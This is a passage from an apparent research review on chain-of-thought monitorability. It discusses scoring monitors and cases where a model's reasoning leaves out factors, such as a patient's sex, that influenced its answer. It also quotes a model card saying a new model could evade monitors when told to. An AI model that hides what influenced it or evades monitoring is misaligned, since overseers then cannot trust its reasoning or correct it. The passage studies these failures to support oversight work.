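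Suppose a hint raises the share from 20% to 80%, so R is 0.75. If 30% of the traces mention the hint's influence, the score is 0.4. The unhinted run serves the same purpose as the reader-only baseline in a continuation test.

This score is too generous when the factor has little effect. If a hint raises the share from 30% to 31%, a monitor needs to detect it in only one of every 31 matching traces to score 1. Bürger and colleagues therefore leave out effects of eight points or less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same score but keeps every question with a positive effect. It also compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the model's actions, or everything, which helps show what the reasoning adds. A monitor that flags every trace would also score 1, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms. Guan and colleagues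 include one, but Bürger and colleagues argue that these experiments usually can't identify traces that the factor definitely didn't influence.

A trace could do very well in a continuation test without mentioning everything that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues gave models difficult medical cases in which the model almost never reached the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either. A second model could presumably use the same traces to reach the right diagnosis.

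This limits the earlier argument that a model has to reveal anything it can't process without writing it down. The model needed its written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but it may have taken the patient's sex into account without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to the factor in question, though they have not yet tested this.

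Length seems to affect monitorability as well as transfer utility. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model even though it wrote less, so shorter chains of thought aren't always harder to monitor.

Developers have begun to report monitorability for new models. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. OpenAI says in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking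 text.

Monitorability can fall because the text has become harder to read or because the model leaves out the relevant fact, even if it writes clearly. A continuation test on the original traces could help distinguish these causes. If small models gained as much from Astra's traces as from its predecessor's, lower monitorability would more likely be due to what the traces omit than to how they are written.

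### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

The best evidence that a small model's success predicts a person's comes from Kirchner and colleagues. They trained a prover model only to satisfy a small verifier, and people also became better at checking its solutions. But the verifier judged finished solutions instead of continuing partial ones, the problems were at school level, and the people checking them were contractors who had only 45 seconds for each. The result might not hold for expert readers with an hour to spend on a research problem.

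Studies that asked people how clear a trace was give less reason for confidence, since neither Pal and colleagues nor Bhambri and colleagues found that traces rated clearer were reliably more useful to models. However, these ratings don't measure how well people can use a trace. People may dislike a long, repetitive trace and still solve the problem with its help, or find a short one clear and miss its mistake.

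Roytburg and colleagues leave the comparison with human readers to future work. Experimenters would need to give people and small models the same questions and prefixes, and measure each against their own baseline without a prefix. The people would have to be new to each question, since having already seen part of the solution would make their baseline unfair. If the prefixes that helped the small models most also helped people most, even among traces of similar length, experimenters would have good reason to use the models, which are cheaper. A second round with errors in the prefixes would show whether the same mistakes mislead both small models and people, which matters more for oversight.
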